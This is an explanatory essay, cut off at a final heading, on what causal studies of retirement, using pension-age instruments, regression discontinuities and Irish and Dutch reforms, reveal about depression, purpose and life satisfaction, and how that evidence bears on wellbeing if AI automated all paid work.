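# What causal studies of retirement reveal about wellbeing after full automation

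## Why retirement is used as evidence about life after full automation

Retirement means leaving paid work late in a career, usually for good and with a pension. On average, retirees are in worse health than people of the same age who still work, and they die sooner. Yet many workers look forward to retiring, and many retire as soon as pension rules allow. Some of retirees' poor health began before they retired, because illness pushes people out of their jobs. Economists have published many studies that try to work out how much. Recently, these studies have also been used as evidence about what would happen to people if artificial intelligence (AI) took over all paid work.

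Whether retirement is linked to more or less depression can depend on who is compared. *Effects of working part-time and full-time on depression in old age* compares about 40,000 older people with themselves at different interviews between 2004 and 2020, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. The same people had slightly more depressive symptoms while working full-time than while retired, the opposite of what a simple comparison of retirees with workers suggests. The gap was 0.135 points on a scale from 0 to 12, on which the average score was about 1.8. This method doesn't rule out other causes, since a person's health may change around the time they stop work for unrelated reasons.

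### Retirement, forced exit and full automation

Statutory retirement happens at the standard pension age, and early retirement before it. Some people retire indirectly, when unemployment, sickness or disability keeps them out of work until their pension starts. It can be hard to tell who is retired, because some people draw a pension while working part-time, or leave a long career and become self-employed. Surveys may measure retirement by whether people work, draw a pension or consider themselves retired. *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health*, which uses a survey of older Europeans, counts people as retired from the first time they describe themselves that way. Fewer than 3.7% went back to work during the follow-up, so treating retirement as permanent introduces little error.

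A forced exit means leaving work against one's wishes because of a layoff, a legal rule or a lack of jobs. Some retirements are forced exits, such as that of a bus driver who wants to keep working but whose contract ends by law at 65.

Full automation is a hypothetical economy in which machines can do all paid work more cheaply than people. The definition includes price because people keep doing work that a machine could do as long as they cost less than the machine, as the economist Stevenson observes in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described much the same end state to Coda Story, as one "where human labor is not needed for anything".

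Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea than full automation. It means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, and it could exist for years without full automation if robots lag behind software. The economist Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, thinks machines are unlikely to take most jobs in the medium run, because in-person physical work is too costly to automate. Some jobs might also survive because customers want a human to do them. Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives babysitters, priests and counsellors as examples in *My last three years of work* (2024). Her essay is one of the few to draw directly on retirement studies.

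### Six outcomes to follow

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, which researchers measure in several ways. Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, often on a ten-point scale. Mood is how they feel from day to day. Purpose is the sense that one's life has a point; the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, includes a question on whether people feel their life has "an important purpose or meaning". European studies often measure depressive symptoms with the EURO-D scale, which covers twelve symptoms, including pessimism, tearfulness, bad sleep and problems with appetite. A score of four or more indicates clinically significant depression. Cognition covers memory, speed and reasoning, which researchers test with tasks such as recalling a list of words. Researchers can count deaths without a questionnaire, but they have to wait years for enough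 deaths to compare.

These measures can diverge, for example in how they relate to income. Stevenson plots countries' average life satisfaction against the logarithm of income per head and finds a straight-line relationship with a correlation of about 0.8, so each doubling of income goes with roughly the same gain in satisfaction in poor and rich countries. By contrast, across 132 countries, people in poorer nations were more likely to say that their lives had meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener traced this pattern to religion, because the link with income disappeared once they took religiosity into account. In Japan, the government has begun to ask people how much *ikigai*, or reason for living, they feel. Higher earners report somewhat more of it, but volunteering and community life matter much more.

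These findings are all correlational, but they suggest that a society made rich by machines might score well on satisfaction while purpose stayed flat or fell, and that anyone who tracked only satisfaction would miss this.

### Why retirement looks like a good comparison

Working-age people who stop working usually lose their pay, and often some of their standing. Balwit points out that research on unemployment therefore mixes the effects of not working with the stress of having less money and the shame of a layoff. Retirement is the most common case in which work ends but an income continues. It carries little stigma, because many people of the same age are retiring too. It also lasts long enough for researchers to see effects that a few months off work would not reveal. In rich countries, men can expect to live around twenty years after retiring, and women somewhat longer.

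Other groups have lived without paid work, but they left fewer records. Balwit considers the landed gentry of early modern Europe, who filled their days with balls, hunting and letter-writing and seem to have been fine, but she concedes that nobody surveyed them. Researchers studying retirement have repeatedly interviewed tens of thousands of people. Pension rules also shift the date of retirement for reasons unrelated to any one person's health, which allows economists to separate cause from correlation.

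### The hopeful reading and the worried reading

On the hopeful reading, full automation would amount to early retirement for everybody. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue this almost literally in *Life after work*, written for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They accept that wages would collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but expect people to live on investments, property and government transfers instead. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. They calculate that if robots took the migrants' place and output rose tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year. Bostrom is also hopeful. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* quotes him as saying that "the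 goal is full unemployment", and he told the journalist Levy, in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, that giving up half of one's waking hours to unloved work is "like a partial form of slavery". The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a milder case in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*. He pointed out that less work need not mean unemployment, since it could take the form of a shorter week, a longer childhood or a longer retirement.

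Most of this argument concerns money, and that part is disputed. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing when automation arrives could be in trouble, though they consider the risk small in rich democracies. Bostrom is optimistic, but he assumes that everything goes very well, including the sharing of the proceeds. Elon Musk predicted that AI would soon make saving for retirement unnecessary, and Schrager (2026) replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics.

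Balwit assumes that everyone has an adequate income and looks to retirement for evidence of whether people would be happy without work. The studies she cites disagree. Men in urban China and in England reported feeling better after they retired, while an American study found that retirement worsened both physical and mental health. She adds that people between 60 and 75, most of whom are retired, tend to report more happiness than younger adults. This comparison is weak evidence because it doesn't separate the effect of retiring from the effect of age. She concludes that losing work to automation "could feel like retiring depending on how total it is", because people would have no reason to feel singled out if nobody worked.

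In the pessimistic view, full automation would be a mass layoff, whether or not people received money to replace their wages. Marinescu cites evidence that losing a job significantly raises the risk of death, and infers that being without one is itself a harm. She argues that governments could replace the lost income, more easily if AI made the economy much more productive, but that the happiness and meaning people get from jobs would be harder to replace. She takes two reasons from the philosopher John Danaher. If machines produce everything that matters, people lose the link between their own efforts and what happens in the world, and with it a sense of achievement. They also lose chances to contribute something of value to others. The economist Pascual Restrepo makes a related point, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Thinking machines won't need us*. He says the economy would collapse if half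 of all workers stopped today, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI* recalls a similar worry from 1930, when John Maynard Keynes wrote that humanity's permanent problem would be "how to use his freedom from pressing economic cares".

Stevenson's version draws on the history of American housework. In the twentieth century, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the labour of running a home. At first the time saved went into higher standards, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. But the work had become less necessary, and many women felt that it no longer served a compelling purpose. Stevenson calls this a "meaning gap" and expects something similar among office workers once AI can do acceptable work quickly. Paid employment helped fill that gap for women, with the share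 in work rising from under a third to 60% by the end of the century, but office workers would not have that option under full automation.

Neither economist is entirely pessimistic. Marinescu allows that people freed from drudgery might find their *ikigai*. Stevenson reports research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired, and her main fear is that institutions and social norms will adapt too slowly. The mortality evidence is also a limited guide to full automation, because the workers who lost their jobs generally lost earnings too, in places where most other people still had work. Retirement studies seem to avoid that difficulty, which may be why people worried about automation cite them too. Acuity Data's *A Note Before We Begin*, an essay in a newsletter series on the loss of meaning, treats early retirement as the clearest evidence that a badly handled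 transition would do lasting damage.

### How near the scenario is

Full automation has not happened. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that skill at individual tasks is not enough to transform an economy, and that much depends on how well AI agents coordinate. When announcing the work, Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, said that agents' abilities had grown exponentially while the wider economy looked "almost remarkably unchanged". He expects the effects to appear in wages before employment.

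Forecasts of the technology itself are far more abrupt. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most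 aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%.

A forecast that moves so far in a quarter could move again, in either direction. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar forecast in October 2026, saying that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Economists tend to expect a slower transition. Tabarrok told Lichtenberg as much in April, and Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, thinks the most likely result is more total leisure without mass unemployment, since many jobs will still require humans. The two groups are partly talking about different things. If software could do all office work, people would still do jobs like nursing, plumbing and building until robots could do them too, and employers take time to reorganise around new technology. So even on the fastest of these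 forecasts, full automation would come some time after AGI.

Anyone who cites retirement as evidence about a world without work needs to answer three questions. First, how does stopping work itself affect people, once researchers have accounted for the ways retirees already differed from workers? Second, which of those effects would also appear in people of 25 or 40 who had not chosen to stop, in a society where nobody else worked either? Third, which outcomes should an AI system track if its purpose is to improve such people's lives?

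## How pension rules separate cause from correlation

A simple comparison of retirees with workers mixes the effect of stopping work with the effects of whatever made people stop. Pension rules can separate the two, but only if several assumptions hold.

### Why retirees and workers are hard to compare

Illness can make people retire. Economists call this reverse causation, because poor health, the supposed effect of retiring, comes first. Slavov and Chung (2025), in *Does Retirement Drive Health or Health Drive Retirement?*, followed Americans who were working full-time when they joined a survey in their fifties. Once people reported that their health had worsened, their probability of retiring rose by 40% compared with people who reported no such decline by 65, and their probability of retiring earlier than planned rose by 56%. They were not significantly more likely to retire on schedule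 or late. These results are preliminary and rely on self-reported health, but they are what we would expect if illness cut careers short.

Traits that surveys don't record can also mislead researchers. Someone with a gloomy temperament may get on badly at work, retire early and report low life satisfaction at every age. Comparing the same people over time, as the study of part-time work and depression did, controls for lasting traits like this one but not for a new illness. Reverse causation and hidden traits both produce selection, the bias that arises when people who retire already differ from people who keep working.

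Retirees may also tell interviewers that their health is worse than it is, because illness is a more acceptable reason for stopping work than wanting to stop. Economists call this justification bias and disagree about its size. *A New Testing Method for Justification Bias Using High-Frequency Data* (Wen, Ye and Zhang, 2024) reviews the earlier tests. Researchers who checked self-rated health against diagnoses and other objective conditions generally found little sign of the bias. Others found a lot of it by looking at how answers vary with employment. One team used an Australian survey in which people answer the same question about disability twice, and examined whether mismatches between the two answers depended on employment.

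Wen and colleagues' new test relies on timing. Retirement may change how people exercise or eat, but their health should take a while to respond, whereas they can report it differently at once. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden drop in self-rated health around the retirement age in Singapore, where a panel survey interviews people every month. Over a long window, retirement lowered self-rated health. As they narrowed the window, the estimate shrank until they could not distinguish it from zero, even though it was no less precise. They concluded that there was no evidence of justification bias, in which retirees report worse health to excuse having stopped work. However, their test covers people who stopped at the official age, when hardly anyone needs an excuse, and someone who stops at 55 may feel more need of one.

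Pension rules can deal with selection but not with misreporting, so many of the studies also use outcomes that don't rely on self-reports, such as grip strength, prescriptions and deaths.

### The estimate as a ratio

An instrument is something that changes whether people retire and affects the outcome in no other way. A pension age is the usual choice. If it meets that description, the effect of retiring is a ratio:

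> effect of retiring = jump in the average outcome at the pension age ÷ jump in the share of people retired at the pension age

An invented example shows why this works. A study measures the wellbeing of 100 people close to the pension age on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty are ill and have already retired without waiting for the pension. Thirty will keep working even after they become eligible for it. The other fifty work until they become eligible and then retire, which raises their wellbeing from 70 to 74.

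| Group | People | Just below the pension age | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, retired regardless | 20 | Retired, 50 | Retired, 50 |
| Working regardless | 30 | Working, 80 | Working, 80 |
| Retire once eligible | 50 | Working, 70 | Retired, 74 |
| Everyone | 100 | 20% retired, average 69 | 70% retired, average 71 |

Just below the pension age, the only retirees are the twenty ill people, who average 50, while the eighty workers average 73.75. This gap of 23.75 points makes retirement look very harmful. Just above the pension age, the seventy retirees average about 67 and the thirty remaining workers average 80. The gap shrinks to about 13 points only because healthier people have joined the retirees. Both comparisons have the wrong sign, since nobody in the example is worse off for having retired.

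Average wellbeing across all 100 people rises by 2 points, from 69 to 71, while the share retired rises by 0.5, from 20% to 70%. Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives +4, which matches what the fifty people gained.

The ill people and the committed workers do the same thing on both sides of the pension age, so they add nothing to either jump. The fifty who respond to the rule are half of the population, so their 4-point gain raises the overall average by 2 points, and their retirement raises the share retired by 50 percentage points. Dividing the first jump by the second cancels out the size of the group and leaves the 4-point gain. Economists call these people compliers because they retire when the rule lets or makes them and would otherwise have kept working. A researcher doesn't need to identify them, and usually couldn't, because a retiree of 66 might be a complier or might have retired regardless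 of the rule.

The 2-point jump is the reduced-form effect, which is the effect of the rule on everyone it covers, before scaling by how many people changed their behaviour. It is useful to a government deciding whether to move the pension age, but measuring the effect of retirement itself requires the scaled number.

In real data the jump in retirement is often much smaller than 50 percentage points, so researchers have to multiply the gap in health by a much larger number. *The Long-Term Impact of Last-Minute Pension System Changes* (Beekers, Knoef and Melenberg, 2025) describes a German study by the economist Peter Eibich in which reaching 60 raised the probability of being retired by about 18 percentage points. He therefore multiplied the gap in health at 60 by about five, which also multiplied any error in the gap by the same amount.

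### What has to be true, and how researchers check it

The method works only if the pension age changes how many people retire. Researchers can check this directly in the data by measuring the jump in retirement at that age. A common rule of thumb requires an F-statistic of at least 10, which compares the size of the jump with its uncertainty. The estimated effect is the change in wellbeing divided by the jump in retirement, so when the jump is close to zero, a chance difference in wellbeing of a fraction of a point can produce a huge estimate.

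It is harder to establish that the pension age affects wellbeing only through retirement. Suppose that, in the example, people also received a payment at the pension age that made everyone one point happier, including the ill people and the committed workers. The average would then rise from 69 to 72, and the estimate would be 3 divided by 0.5, or +6 instead of +4. If retirement rose by only 18 percentage points, the same payment would add more than 5 points to the estimate.

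No test can prove that a pension rule affects wellbeing only through retirement. Researchers start by looking for other rules that take effect at the same age, such as eligibility for public health insurance at 65 in the United States. They also test outcomes that the pension rule could not have changed, repeat the analysis with a made-up cutoff, and look for effects among people whose work the rule could not have altered. If they find an effect in any of these last three checks, something other than retirement is probably influencing the results.

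The source of the pension rule matters too. Employers' pension plans pay out at different ages, and Slavov and Chung point out that people may choose their employers for reasons connected with their health. Governments may raise the public pension age because people have become healthier, which would distort comparisons over time. Comparisons between countries carry similar risks, and Divényi (2020), in *Examining the Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Performance*, points out biases in the standard instruments of cognition research.

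Finally, the rule must not cause anyone to work who would otherwise be retired. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people retire on becoming eligible and gain 4 points each. Ten others are better off by 10 points when retired, but go back to work at the pension age, perhaps because a disability benefit that barred them from working has ended. The overall average rises by 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 0.6 points, and the share retired rises by 0.3. Dividing 0.6 by 0.3 gives an estimate of 2 points, which is less than either group gains from retirement. Researchers can check whether the share retired rises at the pension age among men and women, or among rich and poor. They cannot check this for each person, so they mostly argue that such cases must be rare, which is usually easy to believe for a pension age.

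### Cutoffs in age and in date of birth

A regression discontinuity compares people just below and just above a cutoff. A researcher plots average wellbeing against age in months, fits one line to the people below the pension age and another to the people above it, and extends both lines to the cutoff. The vertical gap between the lines is the jump. In symbols, the simplest version is

> outcome = a + b × (1 if past the cutoff, 0 if not) + a separate slope in age on each side

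where b is the jump. Doing the same with the share retired gives the other half of the ratio. The slopes are there because health and wellbeing change with age anyway. The researcher also has to choose how far from the cutoff to look. People within a few months of it are more alike, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise.

A serious limitation of age cutoffs is that everyone crosses them. Measuring the effect of five years of retirement would require comparing 70-year-olds who reached the pension age at 65 with 70-year-olds who have not reached it yet, and under a single pension age the second group does not exist. Age cutoffs therefore show what happens soon after retirement but miss harm that builds up over years, because such harm produces no jump at the pension age.

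In *The Effect of Retirement on Cognitive Functioning*, Coe, von Gaudecker and colleagues (2009) rejected age cutoffs because they expected any harm from a lack of mental stimulation to accumulate. They used early-retirement windows instead, in which an American employer offers older staff a cash bonus or a better pension for a limited time, typically six weeks to three months. About a fifth of the white-collar men in their sample had received such an offer, and about a tenth of the blue-collar men. Employers would like to target workers whose productivity has dropped, but the law lets them select only broad groups, and the men's health and cognitive scores did not predict who got an offer. Since offers came at many different ages, men of the same age had been retired for different lengths of time, so the researchers could study the effect of each additional year. Their results for cognition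 differed from those of a simple comparison.

Pension reforms also let researchers follow people for longer. When a government changes the rules for everyone born after a certain date, people born just before and just after it live under different rules for years. Researchers can check that the two groups were alike before the reform in traits such as schooling, marriage and health. They can also compare how each group's outcomes change over time, which subtracts any difference that already existed. This assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without the reform, which researchers test by looking at earlier years.

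These designs can measure outcomes a decade later, but the groups they compare often differ little in how long they worked. In the Dutch reform that Beekers and colleagues studied, the two groups' average retirement ages differed by about four months.

### Ireland: a higher pension age without more work

Until 2014, Irish workers with enough social insurance contributions could claim a state pension at 65 if they retired fully. They moved automatically to the ordinary state pension at 66. In March 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the earlier pension from January 2014. Date of birth decided who lost it. ESRI's *New report examines how the increase in the state pension age* explains that people born in December 1948 could still qualify at 65, while people born after 1 January 1949 could not.

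Tuda, Doorley and Sándorová (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of a Pension Age Increase*, compared people born in 1948 with people born in 1949, using a national survey of ageing that interviewed the same people every two years from 2010 to 2016. They found no effect on employment or hours worked in 2014. The share receiving disability payments rose by 12 to 13 percentage points, a result that held in every version of the analysis. The share receiving unemployment benefit rose by between 5 and 13 points, depending on the method.

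Many Irish employment contracts fix a retirement age, which may partly explain why people did not work for another year. An earlier study of the same reform, which also found no change in employment, suggested this explanation. Workers whose contracts ended at 65 still had to leave, and then needed other income until they turned 66. Many people in the sample had also stopped work well before the reform. Across the 2010 and 2012 interviews, only 41% of those born in 1949 and 29% of those born in 1948 had jobs, so few people had careers that the new rule could prolong.

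This makes the reform almost useless as an instrument for measuring how work affects people, because the estimate would have to be divided by the jump in the share retired, which is about zero. The reform did change people's income. The abolished pension had paid up to €230 a week, whereas the main unemployment, illness and disability benefits paid up to €188 in 2014, and claiming them meant being officially unemployed or unfit for work. If people's health had suffered, the smaller payment or the new official status might have been the cause, but extra work could not have been.

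Tuda and colleagues found no effect on overall health, medication, doctor visits or, in nearly all versions of the analysis, grip strength. Their regression discontinuity, which used only the 2014 interviews, showed a rise of 20 percentage points in self-reported depression, but their comparison of the two groups over time did not. A rise that large is weak evidence when it comes from a sample of a few hundred people and appears under only one of two methods.

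The paper is nevertheless a good model of how to test a design. To check whether their method would find effects where none existed, the researchers applied it to having a degree and living in Dublin, which a pension reform should not change at 65, and found no effect on either. A study can pass such tests and still be uninformative about retirement, because they check whether the reform caused the result but not whether it did so by changing how long people worked. Most of the foreign reforms that the researchers reviewed did raise employment, including ones in Germany, Britain and Austria. In any pension study, the effect on employment is therefore worth checking before the results on health.

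### The Netherlands: income as another path

The Dutch reform changed how long people worked. Before 2005, most employees could retire from 55 onwards on generous, tax-favoured early-retirement benefits. In February 2005 the government ended the tax advantage for everyone born in 1950 or later, which cut their pensions and penalised them for leaving early. Beekers and colleagues used official records on more than 115,000 people born within four months of the cutoff. By 65, about 66% of the older group had stopped work, compared with 56% of the younger group.

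The reform seems to have harmed some people's health. At 58, men in the younger group were 0.61 percentage points more likely to have a prescription for anxiety or depression, a difference that faded after the state pension age of 65 years and 3 months. Women in the younger group were 0.46 percentage points more likely to have died by 65. The finding for women is less certain because it disappeared when the researchers used people born in the last five months of 1950 as the younger group.

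The men's prescriptions had already risen at 58, but the two groups' retirement rates diverged mainly between 60 and 65. Beekers and colleagues then looked at people who had stopped work before they were 55, whom the reform could not have kept in their jobs. Men in this group who were born after the cutoff also received more prescriptions between the ages of 57 and 60, most likely because they were worried about a smaller pension. An economist who treated the reform as an instrument for retirement would attribute the overall rise in men's prescriptions to working longer, and conclude that retiring is good for men's mental health.

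The researchers infer that pension ages and pension reforms may be invalid instruments for retirement alone, since they can also affect health through income. They add that earlier studies based on the minimum pension age may have overstated the effect of retirement. This matters for using retirement studies to predict life after full automation, when people might lose their work but keep an income, or lose both. An estimate that combines the effects of retirement and income changes can't be used to predict how wellbeing would differ between those two cases.

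The Dutch evidence counts most heavily against studies of sudden pension cuts, because the reform was itself an unusual, sudden loss that people learned of a few years before they hoped to retire. Someone who reaches a long-established pension age gets money they have been expecting for decades. That money could still bias the ratio, because people who stopped work earlier may cheer up when their pension arrives, and the ratio would count their improvement as an effect of retirement. The Dutch evidence does not show how large that bias would be. Its comparison among early retirees is also less secure than the main one, because people chose to retire early and those who did so may have differed between the two groups. For instance, 28% of the early retirees in the younger group had worked in the private sector, against 25% in the older group. The prescription records also start at 56, after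 the reform, so nobody can check whether the two groups' prescriptions had followed parallel trends before it.

### Whose retirement the estimates describe

Even a perfect instrument gives only a local effect, the average effect among compliers. In most of these studies, the compliers are around 60 or older and have reached an age at which they can draw a pension. They may also be less healthy than other workers their age. Slavov and Chung suspect that a pension is most tempting to people whose health is already failing.

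In the invented example, the ratio is +4 regardless of how retirement would affect the thirty people who keep working. If they love their jobs and would each lose 15 points by stopping, the average effect of all eighty workers stopping would be (50 × 4 − 30 × 15) ÷ 80, or about −3. A study that relies on the pension age can't measure this loss, because these people keep working after they reach it. Full automation would make them stop, along with workers of 25 and 40, whom no pension age affects. Some researchers try to reweight estimates to describe a different population, but that works only if the data include enough people like those in the new population.

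Slavov and Chung tried to get a broader answer without using pension ages. They compared people who retired by 65 without citing health as a reason with people who had not retired by that age, then made the same comparison for people who retired no earlier than planned. Both kinds of retirement were associated with a temporary improvement in self-rated health and with more vigorous exercise. These estimates cover more people than the compliers at a single cutoff, but they assume that people report their reasons accurately and that nothing else changed in their lives at about the time they retired.

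People also know their pension age long in advance, so their wellbeing may change before they reach it. A worker of 64 may already feel relieved, or may have given up on training and promotion. If the fifty compliers in the example gained one of their 4 points in the months before they became eligible, the average just below the pension age would be 69.5 and the ratio would be +3 instead of +4. Reforms that come with little warning avoid this problem, but some of the harm may then come from disappointment. The Irish government gave almost four years' notice, although earlier research found that the announcement did not change when people expected to retire.

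Finally, letting people retire earlier does not necessarily have the opposite effect to making them retire later. A new early pension attracts people who want to leave work, whereas a higher pension age holds back people who had planned to leave and may have made arrangements to do so. Garrouste and Perdrix (2022), in *Is there a consensus on the health consequences of retirement?*, treat retiring, retiring later and retiring earlier as three separate effects, and note that few studies cover earlier retirement because few reforms have made it possible. The effects also depend heavily on people's other options. Bellés-Obrero, Jiménez-Martín and Ye (2025), in *The effect of removing early retirement on mortality*, found that access to flexible retirement reduced the harm done by delaying retirement.

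Even people who retire at the same cutoff differ in whether they wanted to. Most Dutch employment agreements end automatically at the state pension age, so those who stop work then include some who are glad to go and some who would have stayed. A single estimate averages the effects on both groups, so a gain for the first can hide a loss for the second.

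## Effects of retirement on mental health, life satisfaction and purpose

Studies that use pension ages to separate the effect of retirement from differences in age and health mostly find that depressive symptoms fall when people retire, or at least do not rise. They disagree much more about what happens a few years later. Simple comparisons between retirees and other people can make retirement look harmful. Vo and Phu-Duyen (2023), in *Mental health around retirement*, analysed about 150,000 interviews with older Europeans. Retirees averaged 2.25 on the EURO-D scale of depressive symptoms, which runs from 0 to 12, while people who had not retired averaged 1.89. But the retirees were also about twelve years older, and some had stopped work because they were ill.

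### The 40% figure

One widely repeated figure is that retirement raises the risk of clinical depression by 40%. It comes from *Work Longer, Live Healthier* (2013), Gabriel Sahlgren's report for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. The Independent reported it in *Work longer, live healthier?*, along with a rise of about 60% in the chance of having a diagnosed physical condition. The report's catalogue entry lists coverage by the BBC, ITV and several national newspapers, and in Canada, India and China.

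The 40% refers to the long term. In *Being out of work harms your health*, the institute said that health improves at first, a "holiday effect", and deteriorates later. It attributed the figure to retirement itself, not to ill people retiring early.

Sahlgren, writing as Heller-Sahlgren (2016), later made the case in an academic paper, *Retirement Blues*. He followed 8,566 people in ten European countries, who were interviewed in 2004–05, 2006–07 and 2011–12. Some of them passed the state pension age between the first two interviews, which raised their probability of being retired by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on how he defined retirement. He measured the short-term effect by the change in symptoms between those two interviews, and the longer-term effect by the change between the second and third, which were more than four years apart on average.

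He found no short-term effect. In the longer term, retirement raised people's EURO-D scores by 1.70 to 2.74 points and their probability of clinically significant depression by 31 to 50 percentage points. Most newspaper readers who saw "a 40% rise" probably imagined a much smaller effect. About 21% of his sample had depression at the second interview, so 40% more cases would raise the rate to about 29%, whereas a rise of 40 percentage points would take it to 61%.

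Heller-Sahlgren calculated these large estimates from a much smaller difference. Passing the pension age raised scores by 0.29 points on average in the longer term, and he divided this by 0.17, the increase in the share of people retired. Dividing by 0.17 also magnifies any error in the 0.29 about sixfold, for example if he misjudged how symptoms change with age. When he looked only at people closer to the pension age, the estimates fell to between 1.18 and 1.98 points, still large given an average score of about two. About half of the people interviewed in the first round had dropped out by the last, but giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave did not weaken his result.

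His short-term estimate is also too imprecise to establish that there was no effect. It was −0.16 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.8.

### Depressive symptoms at retirement

*Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* (Maddock, Simmons and colleagues, August 2026) uses more years of the same European survey. The researchers followed 10,698 people in 20 countries between 2004 and 2020, all of whom had a job at their first interview and had retired by their last.

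The same people scored 0.16 points lower on the EURO-D depression scale when they were retired than when they were working. The fall was 0.26 points with the statutory retirement age as an instrument. The paper gives two different confidence intervals for this estimate, but neither includes zero. This fall is probably larger because the instrument removes the influence of people who retire as their health fails.

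The design passed the usual checks. The statutory age strongly predicted who was retired, and a made-up retirement age seven years earlier had no effect on symptoms. The benefit is small, however. A fall of 0.26 is equivalent to one retiree in four losing one of the twelve symptoms, or about an eighth of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread.

Maddock and colleagues also estimated how symptoms changed over time, without using the instrumental variable. They fitted a line whose slope could change two years before retirement, at retirement and two years after it. Symptom scores barely changed before retirement, fell by 0.07 points a year for the first two years after it, and then rose by 0.09 points a year. At those rates, scores would return to their level at retirement about three and a half years after it.

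The fall and the later rise may have different causes. The fall probably reflects relief from work, perhaps helped by better sleep or more exercise. Medical Xpress' *Retirement reduces tiredness and depression* (2010) describes research led by Hugo Westerlund of Stockholm University that fits this explanation. Mental and physical fatigue dropped substantially at retirement, along with depressive symptoms, while the risk of diabetes, heart disease and respiratory disease did not change.

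The later rise in depressive symptoms is harder to interpret. The relief may wear off, leaving people no worse off than before. Losing colleagues and a working identity may also do harm that builds up, leaving people worse off than if they had kept working. Or the rise may have nothing to do with retirement, since depressive symptoms become more common in very old age anyway. A single average such as −0.26 is consistent with all three explanations. It could be negative even if retirement eventually does harm, provided most of the interviews took place in the early years. People who stop work for good at 40 would spend nearly all of their remaining life in the later period, so it matters far more for them than the first two years.

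The pattern also depends on where the researchers let the line bend. With bends one year either side of retirement, the fall and the rise were both steeper, but with bends at six or ten years, they found no change in any period. A line that must stay straight for six years averages out a short dip, so this result does not rule out a honeymoon, though it does make a large, steady decline over those six years unlikely.

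Everyone in the sample eventually retired, so the researchers could not compare long-retired people with people of the same age who had never stopped working. The participants were also healthier and better off than the people the study excluded, and Maddock and colleagues think the results apply mainly to ordinary, voluntary retirements.

### Purpose and life satisfaction

A person can have fewer symptoms of depression and still feel less purpose in life. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) studied 8,113 older Americans, who answered seven questions about purpose every four years. For example, they rated how much they agreed that their daily activities often seemed "trivial and unimportant".

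The researchers used Social Security, the American public pension, as their instrument. People can claim a reduced pension at 62 and the full amount between 65 and 67, depending on their birth year. Reaching 62 raised the probability of being retired by 17 percentage points, and reaching the full pension age raised it by another 10.

| Comparison | Difference in purpose (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
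|---|---|---|
| Retirees with workers, allowing for age | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| The same people working and retired | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| Pension ages as instrument | +0.32 | +0.07 to +0.57 |
| As above, retired for 1 to 4 years | +0.37 | +0.08 to +0.66 |
| As above, retired for 4 to 8 years | +0.20 | −0.15 to +0.55 |

Retirees have less sense of purpose than workers, but among people who retired because they had reached a pension age, sense of purpose increased. Yemiscigil and colleagues attribute this difference to selection. A bereavement, for example, can take away someone's sense of purpose and also lead them to retire.

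The estimates may also differ because they describe different people. The two negative estimates cover everyone who retired, while the instrumental-variable estimate covers only people who retired because of the pension rules. Compared with the whole sample, people who responded to the pension at 62 were 44% less likely to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 48% less likely to have had above-median earnings and 36% less likely to have a college degree.

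The researchers conclude that the gains went to poorer workers leaving jobs they disliked. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the characteristics of the compliers (people who retired because they reached a pension age) and did not estimate the effect separately for rich and poor workers. People who responded to the full pension age were more often women but otherwise much like the rest of the sample, and some of the gain may have gone to them.

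The result has other weak points. When the researchers included only people who went from full-time work to full retirement, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant, probably because the group was smaller. The full pension age is also close to 65, when Americans become eligible for public health insurance, which might itself make life easier. The estimates based on the two pension ages were compatible in a statistical test, which is mildly reassuring because no such insurance begins at 62.

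There is less evidence on life satisfaction. Yemiscigil and colleagues cite an American study by Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) in which retirement increased it. An early draft by Picchio and van Ours reports that in the Netherlands, men's retirement improved their own wellbeing and their partners', while women's retirement had hardly any effect on their health or happiness.

Yemiscigil and colleagues found no sign that retirement increases life satisfaction while reducing purpose. They had reason to expect this trade-off, because people tend to find work rewarding but not very pleasant. The researchers suggest that work may not give poorer older people much purpose to begin with. If so, we can infer little from this result about people who do find purpose in their jobs.

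### Partners, single people and women who had to wait

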